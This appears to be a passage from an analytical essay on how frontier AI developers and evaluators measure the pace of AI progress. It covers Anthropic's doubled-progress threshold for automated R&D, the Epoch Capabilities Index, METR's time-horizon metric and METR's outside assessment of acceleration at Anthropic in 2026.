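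California leaves more of the timing to the companies. Large developers must publish a safety framework, follow it, and release a report when they deploy a new frontier model. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* is both its published framework there and the public summary of its framework under the European Code. Making a voluntary document enforceable gives it more weight, but it also gives a company's lawyers a reason to prefer "regularly" or "as appropriate" to a number the company might miss. This may be one reason numerical intervals have not returned.

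### Anthropic's test for doubled progress

Anthropic kept one trigger that depends on the rate of AI progress. Its threshold for automated research covers AI systems that could replace all its research scientists and engineers at up to about five times the cost, or that cause a "dramatic acceleration" of AI progress. In version 3.0, a model would cross the threshold if it could compress two years of progress, at the pace of 2018 to 2024, into one. Anthropic used much the same measure in its version 2 policies.

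Doubling the rate squares the yearly growth factor, because growth compounds. In version 3.4, Anthropic gives the example of a baseline year in which compute grows 3x and algorithms become 3x as efficient, for an effective scale-up of 9x. Two such years give 9 × 9, or 81x, so doubling the rate means reaching 81x in one year. The earlier "~1000x" threshold was likewise roughly the square of the usual 35x.

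As with the earlier threshold, a doubled overall rate requires much more than a doubling of what AI systems contribute. If compute in the example keeps growing only 3x a year, algorithms have to supply the remaining 27x, which is three ordinary years of algorithmic progress in one. In general, if compute normally accounts for a share s of progress on a logarithmic scale and does not accelerate, a rise in the overall rate by a factor m requires everything else to speed up by

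(m − s) / (1 − s)

With s = 0.5 and m = 2, the result is 3. Anthropic also warns that doubling researchers' productivity does not necessarily double progress.

Under version 3.4, current progress must be twice as fast as Anthropic would expect without significant help from AI, and twice as fast as in the fastest period of at least three model generations that it has seen without such help. It must also be plausible that automation accounts for much of the doubling, so that the trend seems likely to accelerate further.

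Anthropic added this detail after its staff raised an awkward case. In that case, easy discoveries run out and progress without AI help would fall from 9x a year to 3x, but AI tools bring it back to 9x. Progress is then twice as fast as it would have been without the tools, because 9x equals two years of growth at 3x, but no faster than before. Anthropic decided that this would not cross the threshold, because the trend might well stay level if other factors kept slowing progress. The company wants to detect the start of recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help build better AI systems at an ever faster pace. It admits that this "has proven difficult to operationalize".

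That is a defensible reading of the threshold's purpose, but it means a company could come to depend on AI systems for much of its research without crossing the threshold, as long as the overall pace of progress stayed level and the systems could not replace the whole research staff. The rule also depends on how fast progress would have been without AI, which nobody can observe. It can't be calculated from a scaling law, because a scaling law describes how one training recipe improves with compute, not how quickly people would have invented a better one.

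### The Epoch index and METR's time horizon

To measure progress at all, a company needs a scale that includes post-training and tools. The Epoch Capabilities Index, from the research organisation Epoch AI, combines many benchmarks into one score, using the method in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*. It assumes that a model's score on a benchmark follows an S-shaped curve:

score = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(C − D)))

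C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and a sets how steeply scores rise. The calculation finds the values of C, D and a that best fit all the known scores at once. This puts models tested on different benchmarks on the same scale, as long as enough benchmarks overlap.

With a = 0.1, a model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty scores 50%. A model 15 points above that difficulty scores 82%, one 30 points above scores 95%, and one 45 points above scores 99%. The last 15 points of capability add less than four percentage points to the score, so a benchmark that the best models have nearly mastered is little help in telling which is stronger. Epoch AI has to keep adding harder tests, or the index will lose precision for the most capable models, where a safety team needs it most.

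Epoch AI scores GPT-4 at 125.8, GPT-5 at 150 and GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, at 167. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* estimated that the best score rose by about 15 points a year after April 2024, roughly 90% faster than before. A later estimate, using data up to September 2026, is 14 points a year.

METR measures progress in working time instead. It collects tasks, mostly in software, and records how long skilled people take to do them. It then fits a curve to a model's chance of success:

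chance of success = 1 / (1 + (t / h)^b)

Here t is the time a person needs for the task, b sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer, and h is the 50% time horizon, the task length at which the model succeeds half the time. With a horizon of one hour and b = 0.87, a model has about a 35% chance of success on a two-hour task and 14% on an eight-hour one. Its chance reaches 80% only on tasks of about 12 minutes. A company that needs reliable work should therefore look at a different point on the curve from a company worried about an attacker with many tries.

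METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026) put GPT-5's time horizon at 214 minutes and estimated that horizons had doubled every 89 days since 2024, compared with every 196 days since 2019. Britain's AI Security Institute and Anthropic later gave doubling times of around four months. In March, METR corrected a modelling choice that had raised recent values by up to 20%. With the 89-day doubling time, an error of that size equals about a month of progress.

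METR estimated in May that an early version of Claude Mythos Preview had a horizon of at least 16 hours, but warned that estimates above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks. If a model can do nearly all of these tasks, the data can't show whether its horizon is 20 hours or 200. Longer tasks would fix this, but someone has to design them and pay skilled people to spend days or weeks on each one.

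Unlike loss, both measures are independent of the tokenizer, allow comparisons between companies, and can reflect gains from reinforcement learning or better tools. But the index is an average over tasks, so it can hide a jump in one dangerous skill, much as average loss can. The horizon is based mostly on software tasks that a program can grade, and it may be a poor guide to whether a model could help someone grow a pathogen.

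### An outside check on the rate

For 11 weeks, from August to October 2026, METR staff tested Anthropic's rate from inside the company by interviewing employees and studying internal data on benchmarks, compute and the use of AI. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published in November, estimates that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025.

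The main measurement used Anthropic's version of the Epoch index. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause. If compute normally accounted for half of progress, as in Anthropic's example, a 1.9x overall rate would mean that progress from everything else was about 2.8 times as fast as before.

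The interval includes 2, so we can't tell from this measurement whether progress has doubled. The estimate also depends on other choices in the analysis. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) gives a range of 1.1 to 2.9 across METR's alternative methods, and 1.4 when METR included models from all developers. METR suggested that Anthropic's earlier scores might be too low, or that its models might be less tuned to benchmarks than others. If the earlier scores were too low, part of the apparent acceleration would be an artefact.

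Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports METR's warning that growth from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make the later rate look faster by comparison. METR also warned that the index covers tasks that are easy to check and may overstate real improvement. It thought about 80% of the acceleration came from the use of AI, but called this very uncertain. Employees in informal polls said the latest internal model made them about 12 times as productive, but METR considered these answers very weak evidence.

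Other researchers can't check much of METR's case. METR discloses that Anthropic removed more than half of the evidence METR found most informative, on the grounds that the details could help other developers move faster. Outsiders also can't repeat the measurement with released models. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz points out that someone looking only at public models could still argue that, apart from one jump, the pace had barely changed. The acceleration becomes clear once three stronger, unreleased models are included. A regulator relying on public scores could therefore have missed the change that Anthropic's threshold is meant to detect.

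People already disagree about whether Anthropic has crossed this threshold. In August the company did not believe its models had reached it. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees that the catastrophic risk from the models of mid-July was low, but considers it plausible that they had already crossed the early-warning threshold. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, thinks the "dramatic acceleration" threshold has been crossed, based on her reading of the assessment and the policy. Techkoll's *Anthropic har aktiverat en del av sitt säkerhetsramverk inför börsintroduktionen* (2026), an AI-written article on a Swedish news site, relays a Financial Times report that Anthropic had activated part of its policy. The article does not identify which part, so it is weak evidence that the company now agrees with Cotra.

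Rodriguez explains in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* that by the time Anthropic reaches this point, it plans to be monitoring all critical development work and to have made its models much harder to steal. Under version 3.4, the company must also get an outside review of any Risk Report that covers such a model if the public version omits information a safety researcher would need. The protections due can therefore depend on whether the rate is judged to be 1.9 or 2.0, although no available measurement is that precise.

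Even a real doubling in the rate of progress takes time to detect. Suppose an index normally rises 15 points a year and the rate doubles to 30. After three months, the index is only 3.75 points higher than it would have been at the old rate. If each model's score has an error of about 2 points, the difference between two scores has an error of about 2.8 points, so the change would be hard to distinguish from noise. A year of data would make it clear, but by then the models would have made two years of progress at the old rate. Version 3.4 therefore still counts expected progress as well as observed progress.

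### Whether capability trends predict or only describe

Extending METR's 2019 to 2025 trend by one year gives the right direction for horizons but a value that is too low by a factor of almost four. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025, had a horizon of about an hour. METR reported a doubling time of about seven months for 2019 to 2025, which implies a horizon of around 3.3 hours a year later. Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, reached about 12 hours.

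Using a more recent trend improves the forecast only if that pace continues. A 16-hour horizon would grow in one year to about 52 hours if it doubled every seven months, 128 hours if it doubled every four months, and 275 hours if it doubled every 89 days. The highest forecast is about five times the lowest, and METR can't determine which is right with its current tasks.

Forecasters did no better at predicting the acceleration at Anthropic. Mowshowitz notes that METR's team had not expected a substantial speed-up and that Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, had expected a factor of only 1.15 to 1.3 for the year. METR now sees no major obstacle to continued progress over the next 12 months. Although it had more data than any outside group before it, it has little confidence in this forecast, partly because its view of the obstacles changed several times during the assessment.

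OpenAI's forecast of GPT-4's loss was far more precise, and it extrapolated across a ten-thousandfold increase in compute. A scaling law predicts a particular model's loss from the planned size of its training run. A trend over time predicts roughly how capable the strongest models will be on a given date, provided that developers keep adding compute and inventing methods at the usual pace. When Anthropic moved a pretraining run from November to January, it changed the date of its next model without necessarily changing what that model will be able to do. A time trend can help a company decide how soon to have its safeguards ready, but not determine whether a particular run will cross a threshold.

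The trends still have an important advantage over loss. GPT-5 outperformed GPT-4.5 on many useful tasks with probably less training compute, and a scale built from task scores, unlike pretraining loss, can show such a gain. An index or a horizon also gives a fair idea, over a few months, of how strong the next model will be on ordinary tasks, but it offers little protection against a sudden gain in one dangerous skill. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, lists the possibility that relevant abilities might change suddenly with scale as a limitation of its misalignment assessment.

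Developers could check the accuracy of their forecasts of danger by recording them before each training run and scoring them afterwards, as OpenAI once planned to do for a range of abilities. The European Code's timeline estimates create part of such a record, but developers give them to regulators and are not required to publish how far off they were.
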